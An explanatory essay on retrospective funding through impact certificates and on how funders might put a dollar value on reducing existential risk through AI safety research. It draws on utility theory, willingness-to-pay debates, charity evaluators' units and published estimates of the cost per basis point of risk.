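# Putting a dollar value on existential risk reduction when paying for it after the fact

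## Paying for good work after it succeeds

Under retrospective payment, a charity or donor, usually called a retro funder, pays for charitable work once the results are known. An ordinary grant-maker reads a proposal, guesses whether the project will work and covers its costs, whereas a retro funder pays in proportion to the good the project did. Salaries still have to be paid in the meantime, so most schemes add an investor, who pays the costs at the start in return for a share of whatever the retro funder pays later. The investor buys an impact certificate, a tradable claim to the credit for the project and so to any retrospective payment.

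Paying for work in proportion to the good it did requires putting a dollar value on that good. A grant-maker can manage without one, since it only has to decide whether a project deserves its budget. The value is especially hard to find for work on existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. One example is AI safety research, which tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing such a catastrophe. A convenient unit for its results is the basis point of existential risk, which has no market price. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a fall in the risk from 5% to 4.99% is one basis point.

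### How the payment works

Scott Alexander gives a standard illustration in *Impact Markets*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A founder needs $1 million to end malaria in Senegal, which would be worth $5 million to the people who live there. Foundations turn the founder down, but investors who know biotechnology find the plan more promising and buy all of the project's impact certificates for $1 million. The founder spends the money and ends malaria in Senegal. The foundations can now see that the plan worked, so they buy the certificates for $5 million, and the investors make a $4 million profit. Had the plan failed, the investors would have lost their $1 million and the foundations would have paid nothing.

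In real schemes, a founder can sell half the certificates and keep the rest, as start-up founders do with shares, and then collect half of any payment. If there are many small investors, each can pledge money on the condition that total pledges reach the minimum the project needs, which protects them from paying for a project with too little money to finish.

Proponents argue for retroactive funding on the grounds that it is easier to see what worked than to predict what will. Alexander points out that penicillin clearly worked and flying cars clearly did not. Someone who runs a grants programme has to choose between ways of fighting disease without being an epidemiologist or having a convenient way to poll the world's epidemiologists. A retro funder can wait to see what works, leaving the forecasting to investors, who have a reason to get it right because they risk their own money.

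In Alexander's example, a quarter of all $1 million malaria projects succeed, each success is worth $5 million, and a foundation cannot tell the good projects from the bad. It has to fund four on average to get one success, at a cost of $4 million. An investor who picks a winner half the time gets a success for $2 million. If the foundation buys that success for between $2 million and $4 million, both are better off. The financial gain comes from the investor's better judgement. If the investor picked no better than the foundation, a success would cost either of them $4 million, and the trade would only save the foundation the time it spends reading proposals.

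Paying for a project after it has succeeded cannot change that project, but it can help fund the next one. *Manifund prediction markets but charity*, a post by a blogger who invested in one of these schemes, compares this to buying a shirt, which gives the shop the money and the motive to stock another. Buying a certificate likewise returns cash to an investor who has shown some skill and can now back another project. The payment does good by shaping what investors expect, since they fund projects today only if they believe somebody will pay enough for successes later.

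### Why safety research is underpaid

A lower risk of extinction is a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. If a piece of safety research is worth one cent to each of the roughly eight billion people alive, it is worth $80 million to them together. But the researcher cannot bill them all or withhold the extra safety from those who don't pay, so each person does best by keeping the cent and hoping that others pay. Lower extinction risk is also an intergenerational public good because its beneficiaries include people not yet born, who cannot pay.

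The researcher's income therefore depends on the few philanthropists and employers who choose to pay, and on how little they can pay and still get the work done. In a 2022 post, Alexander mentions an excellent AI safety researcher whom the big foundations might plausibly value at $10 million a year, meaning they would gladly spend that much to create another researcher as good. The researcher earned an ordinary six-figure engineer's salary. The difference, more than $9 million a year, is surplus, which is the value of a project to its buyer minus what the buyer pays.

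Surplus is normal even when a market works well. People who buy bread would usually pay more for it than the baker charges, which is why they are glad to buy it. The problem with a public good such as this research is that billions of people benefit without paying the researchers, so the world gets less of the work than its beneficiaries would be willing to pay for.

Retrospective payment does not solve this free-rider problem. The retro funder is still a philanthropist paying on behalf of everyone else, and a certificate does not let anyone charge the other beneficiaries. Paying retrospectively can change who bears the risk of failure and who decides what to fund, but the amount of funding still depends on how much the retro funder thinks a success is worth.

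### From the Impact Purchase to ACX Grants

The researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace ran an early trial, called the Impact Purchase, in 2015. They offered $10,000 for finished projects, in ten rounds of $1,000, on the theory that prices might guide altruistic work as they guide commercial production. Each applicant named an asking price, defined as the smallest sum they would accept to have the project's good effects undone. An auction then compared the asking prices with the buyers' own estimates of impact.

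The first round received eight submissions, and The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* records two purchases. Christiano and Grace paid $600 for half of a blog post by Ben Kuhn on whether donation matching works. They also paid $400 for 3% of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties for readers of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a piece of fan fiction that has drawn many people into the effective altruism movement. At those prices, the whole blog post would cost $1,200 and all of Habryka's organising about $13,300.

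The valuations behind the prices were admittedly rough. Christiano and Grace guessed that a full understanding of donation matching would bring effective altruists and similar groups an extra $6,000 a year, that Kuhn had supplied a thirtieth of that understanding, and that the benefit would last three years, which comes to $600 of additional donations. For the parties, they multiplied 1,300 guests by $15 of additional donations per guest and credited Habryka with a quarter of the total, or just under $5,000. They left three of the eight submissions unevaluated, including the mentoring of promising effective altruists, because they found them too hard to assess. They said a systematic error in the dollar figures would hardly matter, because they used the figures only to compare projects. They could therefore judge that one project did about eight times as much good as another without establishing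 what either was worth. The prices in the Impact Purchase then depended on these comparisons, the asking prices and the fixed pot of $1,000.

Outside investors first took part in a test that Alexander ran in 2023 with the founders of Manifund, a charity with a website for funding projects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*, investors spent $33,220 on 18 projects related to forecasting. Five judges then valued each project, and Alexander offered the median of their valuations. The offers totaled $21,125, which rose to $31,125 after he and Austin Chen of Manifund raised the offers for two projects they especially liked. Three of the 18 projects made a profit. The best of them, a series of workshops on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, turned $300 into $7,500.

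The judges' experience suggests that valuing projects in retrospect is hard. When they considered a scheme to fund investigative journalism in India, one judge recommended $50,000 while the median was $1,000. Alexander blamed this on the project being unfinished, which meant the judges still had to predict its results. The Maryland workshops, however, had taken place, and 60 students had come instead of the expected ten. Alexander guessed how many would become committed effective altruists and what they would then accomplish, and arrived at a value of $100,000. Most judges settled between $5,000 and $10,000. Although the judges knew how the workshops had gone, the value still depended on what the students would go on to do, and this difficulty is worse for safety research.

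The next market was more ambitious. Alexander received 351 proposals for ACX Grants 2024, paid for 34 of them directly and invited the others onto an impact market on Manifund. Astral Codex Ten named five prospective buyers of the successes:

- future rounds of ACX Grants;
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both support work on humanity's long-run prospects;
- the Animal Welfare Fund;
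- the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports the movement's own projects.

Together these funders gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year. For legal reasons, investors could take their winnings only as credit to donate to other charities. The funders' commitment was also loose. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* described them as interested in giving prizes, and Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* let each choose a valuation method. Alexander warned investors that a certificate might have only one or two possible buyers and would be worthless if they were unimpressed.

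Investors were wary, and halfway through, interest was so low that Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. Alexander had already given direct grants to the proposals that looked obviously good, which left investors with the doubtful ones. Manifund reported that by May 2024 investors had put about $50,000 into 12 projects valued at about $200,000 in total, which gave them roughly a quarter of the certificates. Its staff wrote that they had not yet found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

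The retro funders were to make their awards in 2025, judging each finished project as they would a grant application that was certain to succeed. Alexander later found that he could not apply this principle. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, he called it "meaningless/underspecified" because a finished project, unlike an application, has a track record. He could ask his expert evaluators what they thought the outcome was worth, or somehow disguise the finished project as a new proposal and see how much they would grant it. In October 2025, a year and a half after the market opened, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* announced 42 new grants and added that Alexander had not yet got to the impact certificates. The other four funders do not appear to have published any payments either.

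By 2026 much of the enthusiasm had gone. Manifund proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference where Christiano and Alexander were both speaking, and nobody signed up. Manifund mainly blamed the small scale of its trials. It had hoped they would prove the idea, but a small market needs much the same apparatus as a large one, and few people have both the skill to price unusual charitable projects and the time to do it for a few hundred dollars. Manifund now suggests that many founders should set up ordinary companies, which can sell shares to early backers and later accept prizes from large funders, under well-established law. It still considers impact markets the best way known to coordinate philanthropy at large scale, and thinks new fortunes from AI make this a good time to return to them. It plans to start with demonstrations in pretend dollars, backed by published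 calculations of how much good each piece of work did.

### The dispute over "true value"

Two worked examples that circulated around the 2024 market show how unsettled the price was. In Alexander's example, a campaign raises $50,000 from investors and gets an animal rights law passed in Norway. An animal charity then pays $75,000, the most it would have spent beforehand to secure such a law. In Manifund's example, a team asks for $5,000 to build a model for forecasting pandemics, the model proves useful to hospitals, and a foundation pays $18,000 for what it considers "$18,000 of impact". Alexander bases the $75,000 on the charity's other opportunities to spend its money, but Manifund gives no source for the $18,000.

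*Retro funder profile & Manifund team recs* (Munn, 2024) introduced the round's funders to prospective investors. In the discussion of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, several people tried to establish what those funders would be paying for. One defined a project's true value to a funder as the amount at which the funder would be indifferent between making the project happen and keeping the money for other uses. He worried that a funder who always paid that much would be left with no surplus.

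Another commenter replied that "true value" could also mean what a free market would pay AI safety researchers if it correctly counted the reduction in existential risk, an intergenerational public good. She added that funders who paid on that basis would pay more than they do through grants. The first commenter accepted the distinction but said this second meaning almost never affects a decision and is not a useful concept.

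The discussion produced one rough figure, from a commenter who suggested in passing that a year of good AI safety research might have a "true value" in the seven figures, while admitting to not quite understanding the term. The commenter gave no calculation, and nobody separately estimated what a perfect market would pay, so the dismissal is hard to assess. If a perfect market would pay roughly what funders already pay, the notion is harmless but of no practical use. If it would pay a thousand times as much, a funder who promises to reward a project's "impact" and an investor who takes the promise literally may have very different sums in mind.

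Suppose a team of safety researchers needs $1 million, and an investor provides it. The work succeeds and lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million in absolute terms, for example from 5% to 4.9999%. That is a hundredth of a basis point, so the project reduced the risk at a cost of $100 million per basis point. Suppose also that everyone agrees on the size of the reduction and that it would not have happened without the project, which is far more than any real retro funder could know. The investor now holds a certificate for the work, and its value depends on whose valuation counts: that of one funder with a limited budget, that of everyone now alive, or one that includes the people who will be born only if humanity survives.

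## What it means to turn utility into dollars

Any valuation a retro funder chooses has to convert an amount of good into a sum of money. Economists measure the good in utility, a number for how good an outcome is, either for a person or according to someone's moral view. Utility has no dollar price of its own. The same gain can be worth $5 to one person and $500 to another, and a person may demand far more to give something up than they could pay to get it. A dollar figure therefore depends on whose money the funder measures in, how rich that person is, what situation they start from and how large the change is.

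### Dividing by what a dollar does

For a small change, the conversion is a division:

dollar value = change in utility ÷ marginal utility of money

The marginal utility of money is the extra utility that one more dollar brings. If a dollar brings someone 2 units of utility and a bicycle brings 600, the bicycle is worth $300 to them. Doubling both utility numbers would still give $300.

An extra dollar usually does less for a person who already has many. In a common model of this, utility is the natural logarithm of income. At an income of y dollars, one more dollar then adds about 1/y units of utility, so a small gain of g units is worth about g × y dollars. A gain of 0.01 units is worth about $500 to someone who earns $50,000 a year and about $5 to someone who earns $500 a year. The richer person would give up 100 times as many dollars for the same gain because each dollar adds about one-hundredth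 as much to their utility.

Observation cannot confirm that the logarithm is right. People's choices show which outcomes they prefer and what they would trade for them, but many different utility scales predict exactly the same choices, as Hammitt (2026) explains in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*. If someone would pay at most $300 for a bicycle, it is worth $300 to them on all of these scales, while the utility of a dollar at high and low incomes varies from scale to scale. To compare how much a dollar benefits a rich person and a poor one, an economist has to add an assumption, such as that a year of life is equally good for both or that both use a happiness survey's ten-point scale in the same way.

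### Paying for a benefit and being paid to go without

When a change is large, the payment itself alters how much the person values a dollar, so the dollar value of the change depends on whether they pay or are paid. Willingness to pay for a benefit is the most a person could pay for it without ending up worse off than before. Willingness to accept is the least money that would leave them as well off without the benefit as with it. For a benefit, economists call willingness to pay the compensating variation, because the payment cancels the change, and willingness to accept the equivalent variation, because the money has the same effect as the change. For a harm, the compensating variation is what the person would accept for bearing it, and the equivalent variation is what they would pay to avoid it.

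Under logarithmic utility, a person with income y would pay at most y × (1 − e^(−g)) for a gain of g units, and would need to be paid at least y × (e^g − 1) to go without it. At an income of $50,000 and a gain of 0.01 units, those amounts are $497.51 and $502.51, so the simple formula's $500 is a good approximation of both. For a gain of 5 units, they are $49,663 and about $7.4 million, because the first amount is limited by the person's income while the second has no upper limit.

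According to *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis* (Hammitt, 2015), the gap is often wider in practice than standard theory can explain. When it is wide, a policy's benefits may exceed its costs on one measure and fall short of them on the other.

The gap is widest for a person's own life. Suppose someone has $1 million and no heirs, and money is worthless to them after death. Their utility is zero if they are dead and the natural logarithm of the ratio of their wealth to $10,000 if they are alive, so living with only $10,000 would be no better than death. With $1 million, life is worth 4.6 units. The results below assume that this person maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

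| Risk of death | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $4.61 | $4.61 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $460 | $461 |
| 1 in 100 | $45,000 | $47,600 |
| 1 in 10 | $369,000 | $668,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $900,000 | $99 million |
| Certain death | $990,000 | No sum is enough |

For the two smallest risks, dividing either sum by the risk gives about $4.6 million, which economists would call this person's value of a statistical life. The person has only $1 million and could never pay that much. Marginal Revolution's *Why they might drum me out of the Economists’ Corp* (2006) describes the same extremes in a discussion of a hospital patient on a ventilator. A selfish person would pay their entire wealth to live, while the sum they would accept to die is infinite or undefined. The post treats a gap this large as a sign that the method no longer works.

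### Broome's problem

The philosopher John Broome made a related objection in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). On one common interpretation, a project passes a cost-benefit analysis if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off. Nobody can compensate the dead, so a single death would count as an infinite cost, and no project that killed someone could pass, even if it saved millions from great suffering. Broome thought some such projects were obviously worthwhile.

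The economist E. J. Mishan proposed measuring the cost of deaths from a government project by adding up the sums people would accept for the risk it imposes on them. Governments seldom know in advance whom a project will kill. Each person faces a small extra risk, and most people would accept a modest sum to bear it.

Broome replied that Mishan's method takes advantage of people's ignorance. Suppose a computer has put the names of those whom a project will kill in a sealed box. While the box stays shut, everyone faces a small risk and will accept a small payment. If someone opens it, those named will refuse any sum and the project will fail the test, even though the same people die in both cases. The method would also favour killing a thousand unknown people over killing one known person. And if people ignore a risk of one in ten million, a country of 50 million could kill five people at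 random and record no cost. The government knows all along that somebody will die for whom no payment would be enough. Broome concluded that valuing deaths through people's attitudes to risk is worthless.

Broome took this to mean that money is too limited a measure, not that life has infinite value. If no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, nobody would infer that fine weather is infinitely valuable, only that roses are a poor measure of large losses. Money can measure larger losses than roses can, but in Broome's words it is "not long enough to encompass life and death". The formula divides the loss of utility by the marginal utility of money, which is zero for a dead person, so it gives no finite sum even if the loss of utility is finite.

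Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, accepted that money is a misleading measure when the person doing the valuing is about to die, but defended the method for small risks. Someone who will almost certainly survive can expect to use nearly all of their money, so the price they put on a small risk is a fair guide to the utility at stake. The price is not a fair guide at high risks. The person in the table would pay $900,000 to cut a risk of death from 90% to 80% but only about $400,000 to cut it from 20% to 10%, although each cut prevents a tenth of a death on average. A government that followed willingness to pay would therefore favour a few people in great danger over a larger number in moderate danger, and might save fewer lives.

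Linnerooth's defence addresses measurement but doesn't answer Broome's complaint about compensation, because the people who die have still lost everything in return for a small payment. That complaint matters less to a retro funder, who wants to know how much good a cut in risk did and is not asking anyone to accept a danger. Broome has since moved closer to this position. In *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) still rejects adding up what people would pay, but grants that the sums are informative once adjusted for how much money is worth to different people.

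Broome (2024), in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, also argues that valuing a risk of death requires valuing the death itself. A risk is bad only because of what might happen, so the utility of removing a one-in-10,000 risk of death is one ten-thousandth of the utility of preventing a certain death. Broome puts a price on a life by asking how much society should spend to save it. This price is finite because the rest of society survives and can use the money for something else, so the marginal utility of money is not zero.

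### When everybody would die

That solution fails for extinction. No payment could compensate people for certain extinction, because nobody would be left to use the money. They could pay no more than everything they own to prevent it, but that limit reflects their wealth, not what they would lose. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, once confused the two. It set a low value on a year of healthy life partly because a higher value would have implied that more was at stake than all the resources in the economy. In 2021 it called that reasoning a mistake and saw no reason in principle why the value at stake could not exceed the size of the world economy.

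The safety project in the running example avoids most of this difficulty because it changes extinction risk by only one in a million. If the person in the table faced a 5% risk, a cut to 4.9999% would be worth about $4.85 to them. That is slightly more than the $4.61 in the table, because someone with a 5% chance of dying expects to get a little less use from their money.

Whether people must buy safety or already have a right to it also makes almost no difference here. If they have no such right, the relevant sum is what they would pay for the risk reduction. If they do, AI developers are imposing a risk on them, and the relevant sum is what they would accept to bear it. Both sums are $4.85 in this model, but at a risk of one in two, the second would be more than a hundred times the first.

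A retro funder can therefore put a dollar value on one such project without first pricing the survival of humanity. The funder can't scale that value up to price survival itself, because multiplying $4.85 by a million gives $4.85 million, which is more than this person could pay for anything. The $4.85 also covers only what the person would pay for their own survival. Broome notes that the human species may have a value apart from the wellbeing of its members. If so, a measure based on individual wellbeing leaves out part of what extinction would destroy.

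### Water and diamonds

The difference between one project and the survival of humanity illustrates an old puzzle about prices. Water costs almost nothing even though it keeps people alive, while diamonds cost a great deal and are mostly ornamental. Lozada gives Adam Smith's terms for the two kinds of value as "value in use" and "value in exchange".

Suppose a household would pay $1,000 for its first bucket of water each day, $100 for the second, $10 for the third, $1 for the fourth and 10 cents for the fifth. The five buckets are worth $1,111.10 in total and $222.22 on average, but the marginal value, the value of the last bucket, is 10 cents. If water is plentiful, the price will be about 10 cents, since the household would not buy a fifth bucket for more. Diamonds cost more because they are scarce enough that the last one sold still goes to someone who values it highly. The price of water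 is therefore a poor measure of what the household would lose if all its water disappeared.

Safety works in a similar way. If the person in the table faced certain death, they would pay up to $990,000 for a 0.01% chance of survival. If they already had a 99.99% chance, they would pay only $460 for the last 0.01%. To go from certain death to certain survival, they would still pay no more than $990,000, because they run out of money. That is an average of $99 for each 0.01%.

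A retro funder buying one more safety project needs to know its marginal value, for example the value of reducing existential risk from 5% to 4.9999%, given everything other people are already doing. Dividing the value of human survival by the number of safety researchers gives an average, which could be far from what one more researcher adds.

### Adding up rich people's and poor people's dollars

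Extinction would affect everyone, so finding a dollar value for the whole population means adding up what different people would pay. Suppose a project gives 0.01 units of utility each to someone who earns $50,000 and someone who earns $500. The first would pay $500 for it and the second $5. The richer person accounts for 99% of the $505 total, although both benefit equally.

The distortion does more harm when a policy helps some people and hurts others. In an example from Broome, a rich man named Dives finds that the hovel of a poor man, Lazarus, slightly spoils the view from his castle. Dives would pay more to have it moved than Lazarus would need as compensation for living somewhere worse. If nobody pays Lazarus, the move helps Dives a little and hurts Lazarus a lot, but it still passes a test that adds up gains and losses in dollars.

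Broome mainly criticizes the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of the damage from carbon emissions. The agency valued lives by what people in each country would pay to reduce their risk of death, assumed that this amount rises in proportion to income, and made no further adjustment. One Swiss life then counts about as much as 20 Bangladeshi lives. The agency defended this approach with the principle that a change is an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers, even if they don't. Broome replies that economists discredited the principle about 70 years ago. Tibor Scitovsky had shown in 1941 that it can rank one situation above another and also the second above the first.

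The usual remedy is distributional weights. An analyst multiplies each person's dollars by a number proportional to that person's marginal utility of money, so that equal gains in utility count equally. In the two-person example, the poorer person's $5 becomes $500 in the richer person's dollars, and the total is $1,000. In the poorer person's dollars, the total is $10. Both totals represent the same amount of utility, so a weighted total means little unless the analyst states the income level of the person whose dollars are used.

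Broome would choose weights that make a year of healthy life worth the same for everyone. The analyst should then apply each person's weight to everything that person values. Raising only the value placed on poor people's lives would steer resources toward their safety and away from things they might want more.

How much the weights should differ is uncertain. Under logarithmic utility, a dollar does 100 times as much for someone 100 times poorer. Broome suggests that the marginal utility of money may fall faster as income rises, and at the rate he considers reasonable, the dollar would do about 630 times as much. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, separate this correction for marginal utility from any extra priority a government might give disadvantaged people for fairness.

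Hammitt concludes that somebody has to choose the weights by judgement, because no observation can settle them. US government guidance endorsed weights in 2023, but officials revoked it in 2025. Leaving the weights out is also a judgement, since it assumes a dollar is equally valuable to everyone. Broome considers that assumption a much worse approximation than treating healthy years as equal.

### The units that funders use

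Two large charitable funders make these choices explicitly and publish the results. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines a "Coefficient Giving dollar", written $CG, as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient uses logarithmic utility, so $1 for someone who earns $500 is worth $CG 100. It values a year of healthy life at $CG 100,000, the same as raising 200 people's incomes by 1%. That figure is within the wide range of existing estimates. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for an extra healthy year, which is $25,000 to $500,000 at the reference income.

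GiveWell, which recommends health and anti-poverty programmes to donors, sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1. On this scale, GiveWell (2025) values preventing a year of ill health or disability, adjusted for severity, at 2.3. Saving a newborn's life counts for 84, a five-year-old's for 134 and a forty-year-old's for 86.

Doubling a person's income is worth about 0.69 logarithmic units, whatever the starting income, and Coefficient values each unit at $CG 50,000. For deaths, the table uses a method that Open Philanthropy adopted in 2021, which converts GiveWell's value for a life into a number of healthy years.

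| Benefit | GiveWell's units | $CG |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling one person's income for a year | 1 | about 35,000 |
| One year of healthy life | 2.3 | 100,000 |
| Saving a newborn's life | 84 | about 3.7 million |
| Saving a five-year-old's life | 134 | about 5.8 million |

These numbers have changed considerably. Early in 2019, GiveWell valued a child's life at 48 units, based mainly on its staff's opinions. It then paid for a survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, who put more weight on saving lives than the staff had, and raised the figure to 100. The current differences by age come from a 2020 survey of about 70 of GiveWell's largest donors. GiveWell describes the result as a series of ad hoc adjustments and says it remains unsatisfied with it. Open Philanthropy doubled its own value for a healthy year in 2021 and admitted that any particular number was fairly arbitrary.

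Some people reject the exchange. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports on a repeat of the survey in Kenya in 2025. About a quarter of respondents said that no number of cash transfers to poor families could outweigh saving one more child. Taken literally, these answers put an infinite price on a life, as Broome's victims do, and no finite weight can represent them.

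Evaluators who share a unit can still disagree about a particular grant. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), researchers from Coefficient and GiveWell assessed samples of each other's grants. They came close to agreeing on GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient's grants looked about three times as cost-effective under Coefficient's methods as under GiveWell's. Many of Coefficient's grants pay for research and policy work, whose estimated value depends heavily on guesses about the chance of success and how long the benefits last. Estimating the value of safety research requires the same kind of guesses.

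A $CG is also different from a dollar that the funder would pay. Coefficient Giving counts a healthy year as $CG 100,000, but under the standard in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it expects to buy one for $100 or less. An investor who expected a $100,000 cheque for a project that had done "$100,000 of good" would overestimate the payment by a factor of at least 1,000.

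Neither scale includes a value for a basis point of existential risk. Open Philanthropy limited its unit to present human health and wellbeing and kept work on the far future separate because it did not want to force everything into a single framework. A retro funder could still use $CG 100,000 per healthy year, but it would have to decide how many healthy years a cut in extinction risk saves and whether to count the years of people not yet born.

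## The value to a funder with a limited budget

A project's value to a funder is the sum at which the funder is indifferent between paying for the project and keeping the money. This is the first meaning of "true value" from the 2024 discussion. A retro funder can apply this definition to a finished project by imagining that the project had not yet happened but was certain to succeed. The commenter who proposed the definition added that the sum depends on how much money the funder has and what else the money could do. Two funders who agree about a project's benefits can therefore value it differently.

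### What the last dollar buys

Suppose a foundation has $8 million and wants to do as much good as it can. Three projects apply, and each can use any sum up to its full cost.

| Project | Full cost | Utility | Utility per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | 40 million units | 20 |
| B | $3 million | 36 million units | 12 |
| C | $5 million | 50 million units | 10 |

The foundation should start with the projects that do the most good per dollar. It pays for A and B in full and gives its remaining $3 million to C. Its last dollar buys 10 units of utility, which is its funding bar, the minimum good per dollar it accepts.

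Now a fourth project, D, comes along that would produce 20 million units. To pay for D, the foundation has to take money from C, where each dollar produces 10 units. If it moved $2 million, C would lose exactly the 20 million units that D supplies, so D is worth $2 million to the foundation:

funder's value = utility of the project ÷ utility bought by the funder's last dollar

The formula doesn't include D's own budget. The foundation should gladly fund D if D needs only $500,000, since it would give up 5 million units and gain 20 million, but it should turn D down if D needs $3 million.

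The same formula converts a person's utility into dollars, except that a charity's dollar is worth what it buys for other people. As with a person, the formula works best when the payment is small compared with the budget. For a project that produces 54 million units, it gives $5.4 million. But only $3 million can come from C. The rest must come from B, where each dollar does more good, so the project is worth $5 million. No project can be worth more than $8 million to this foundation, however much good it does.

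Another participant in the 2024 discussion noted that the value to the funder still depends on ordinary wages, because the funder's other opportunities mostly involve paying salaries. If every project's costs doubled, A would take $4 million and B the other $4 million, at 6 units per dollar. D would then be worth $3.3 million to the foundation, although it would do no more good than before.

### Why the value of survival cancels out

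Multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change the projects' ranking or their dollar values. If the foundation decides that all its projects do a thousand times as much good as it thought, it still ranks A above B and B above C. D now produces 20 billion units and the last dollar buys 10,000, so D is still worth $2 million.

This matters for existential risk because people disagree widely about how much is at stake. Let V be the utility of humanity's survival. The project in the running example cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, so its utility is V ÷ 1,000,000. If the funder's last grants reduce the same risk at a cost of $100 million per basis point, its last dollar buys V ÷ 1,000,000,000,000. Dividing the project's utility by the utility of the last dollar gives $1 million, and V cancels out. A funder who cares only about people alive today would therefore pay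 the same amount as one who expects humanity to settle the galaxy, provided that both spend their last dollar on reducing extinction risk at this price.

V no longer cancels if the funder's last dollar goes to something other than reducing extinction risk. Suppose a foundation spends most of its money on malaria nets and then decides that survival matters a thousand times more than it had assumed. The nets do as much good as before, so the safety project becomes a thousand times more valuable in dollars. A consistent foundation would then move money from nets to safety until it had funded the best safety projects. Its last dollar would then also buy a reduction in extinction risk, and V would cancel again.

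For a funder who works only on existential risk, then, the difficult question is what one more basis point costs.

### Guesses from 2021

Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) reviews several attempts by people in the effective altruism movement to answer that question. The best known began in 2021, when a researcher asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much the movement should pay to reduce the chance of existential catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. The researcher wanted to decide which risks deserved attention. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million. At $100 million per basis point, removing all of that risk would be worth only $1 million, so most asteroid projects would cost too much.

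The researcher's own answer was a sliding scale:

- At about $100 million per basis point, the movement should fund a project if the estimate of its effect is robust.
- At about $300 million, it should probably fund urgent projects but study the others first.
- At about $1 billion, it should probably hold back, though some research and seed money would make sense.
- Well above $10 billion, it should say no.

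The researcher got the first number from a project that people had recently begun to consider worth funding, though they had learned little new about it. This suggested that its cost per basis point was close to the bar for funding. The researcher then adjusted for probably being too optimistic about the project and for money that might arrive later. Nobody else could check the calculation because the researcher would not name the project. A friend reached a similar figure by dividing all the movement's money by all the remaining risk, then adjusting because the last dollar reduces risk by less than the average dollar.

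A different commenter applied the indifference test almost directly, by asking how much likelier a catastrophe would become if the movement lost some of its money. The commenter assumed the movement had $50 billion and guessed that the risk over the next century was 10%, that losing $2 billion would raise it to 10.13%, and that losing everything would raise it to 17%. The $2 billion loss adds 13 basis points of risk, or one for every $154 million. The whole $50 billion prevents 700 basis points, at an average of $71 million each, so the last $2 billion reduces risk less than half as much per dollar as the average. This is the right method for finding a funder's value, but the inputs are guesses, and few people can intuitively distinguish a risk of 10.13% from one of 10.2%.

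The wording of the question also affected the answers. One participant first estimated that $100 million of typical spending on humanity's long-run future would buy a basis point. The participant then imagined taking $100 million from the organisations doing this work in exchange for one basis point, found the trade clearly bad, and cut the figure to $50 million. A funder with consistent preferences would give the same price whichever way the question was asked.

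In 2022, the researcher who had asked the question added a warning that the figures were off-the-cuff and that other people might build too much on them, as some did. Sempere mentions a long private list of prices for the movement's projects, derived by working backwards from the researcher's estimate. A charity evaluator used the median of the published answers, about $1 billion, as a tentative standard for its recommendations. Several later figures that seem to support one another are therefore partly based on the same guesses.

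### Comparisons with saving lives

Another answer to the 2021 question began with the cost of saving a life through the best health charities, about $5,000. With eight billion people alive, a basis point of extinction risk is equivalent to 800,000 expected deaths. Preventing that many deaths at $5,000 each would cost $4 billion. (The commenter assumed seven billion people and got $3.5 billion.)

This value is legitimate only for a funder whose last dollar goes to health charities and who counts only people now alive. It also treats every life as equally long, though health charities mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average victim of extinction would. The cost of saving a life might also rise above $5,000, since a funder spending $4 billion would exhaust the cheapest opportunities. And if extinction were likely within a few years, a child saved from malaria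 would gain only those years, which would make health charities a worse alternative than they appear at $5,000 per life.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave a much larger figure in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Cotra was helping to decide how Open Philanthropy should divide its money between the long-run future and more immediate causes such as global health, which required knowing what the last dollar in each category would achieve. Cotra's team estimated that money for the long-run future could reduce existential risk at a rate of about $200 trillion per world saved, which Sempere converts to $20 billion per basis point.

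The estimate came from research on responding faster to new pathogens. The team chose this work because it could absorb a lot of money and its benefits didn't depend on very speculative reasoning. The team wanted to check whether more money could be spent well in the long-run category even in a cautious scenario. Cotra considered the estimate conservative and thought spending on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time.

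Cotra's figure of $20 billion per basis point is a cautious estimate of what money can achieve, so it is a high estimate of what a basis point costs. A funder that can always buy a basis point for $20 billion should never value one at more than that, and should value one at less if it has cheaper options. Funders cannot actually have been working at that price, because the $50 billion that people attributed to the movement in 2021 would have bought only two and a half basis points in total.

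### Sempere's thresholds

Sempere argues that people have overvalued existential risk projects by confusing a benefit's value with the price they should be willing to pay for it. Sempere would pay $6,000 for good headphones if there were no other way to get them, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be foolish. Likewise, a figure based on $5,000 per life can help a donor choose between health charities and existential risk, but a donor who has already chosen existential risk should look for the cheapest basis point of risk reduction available.

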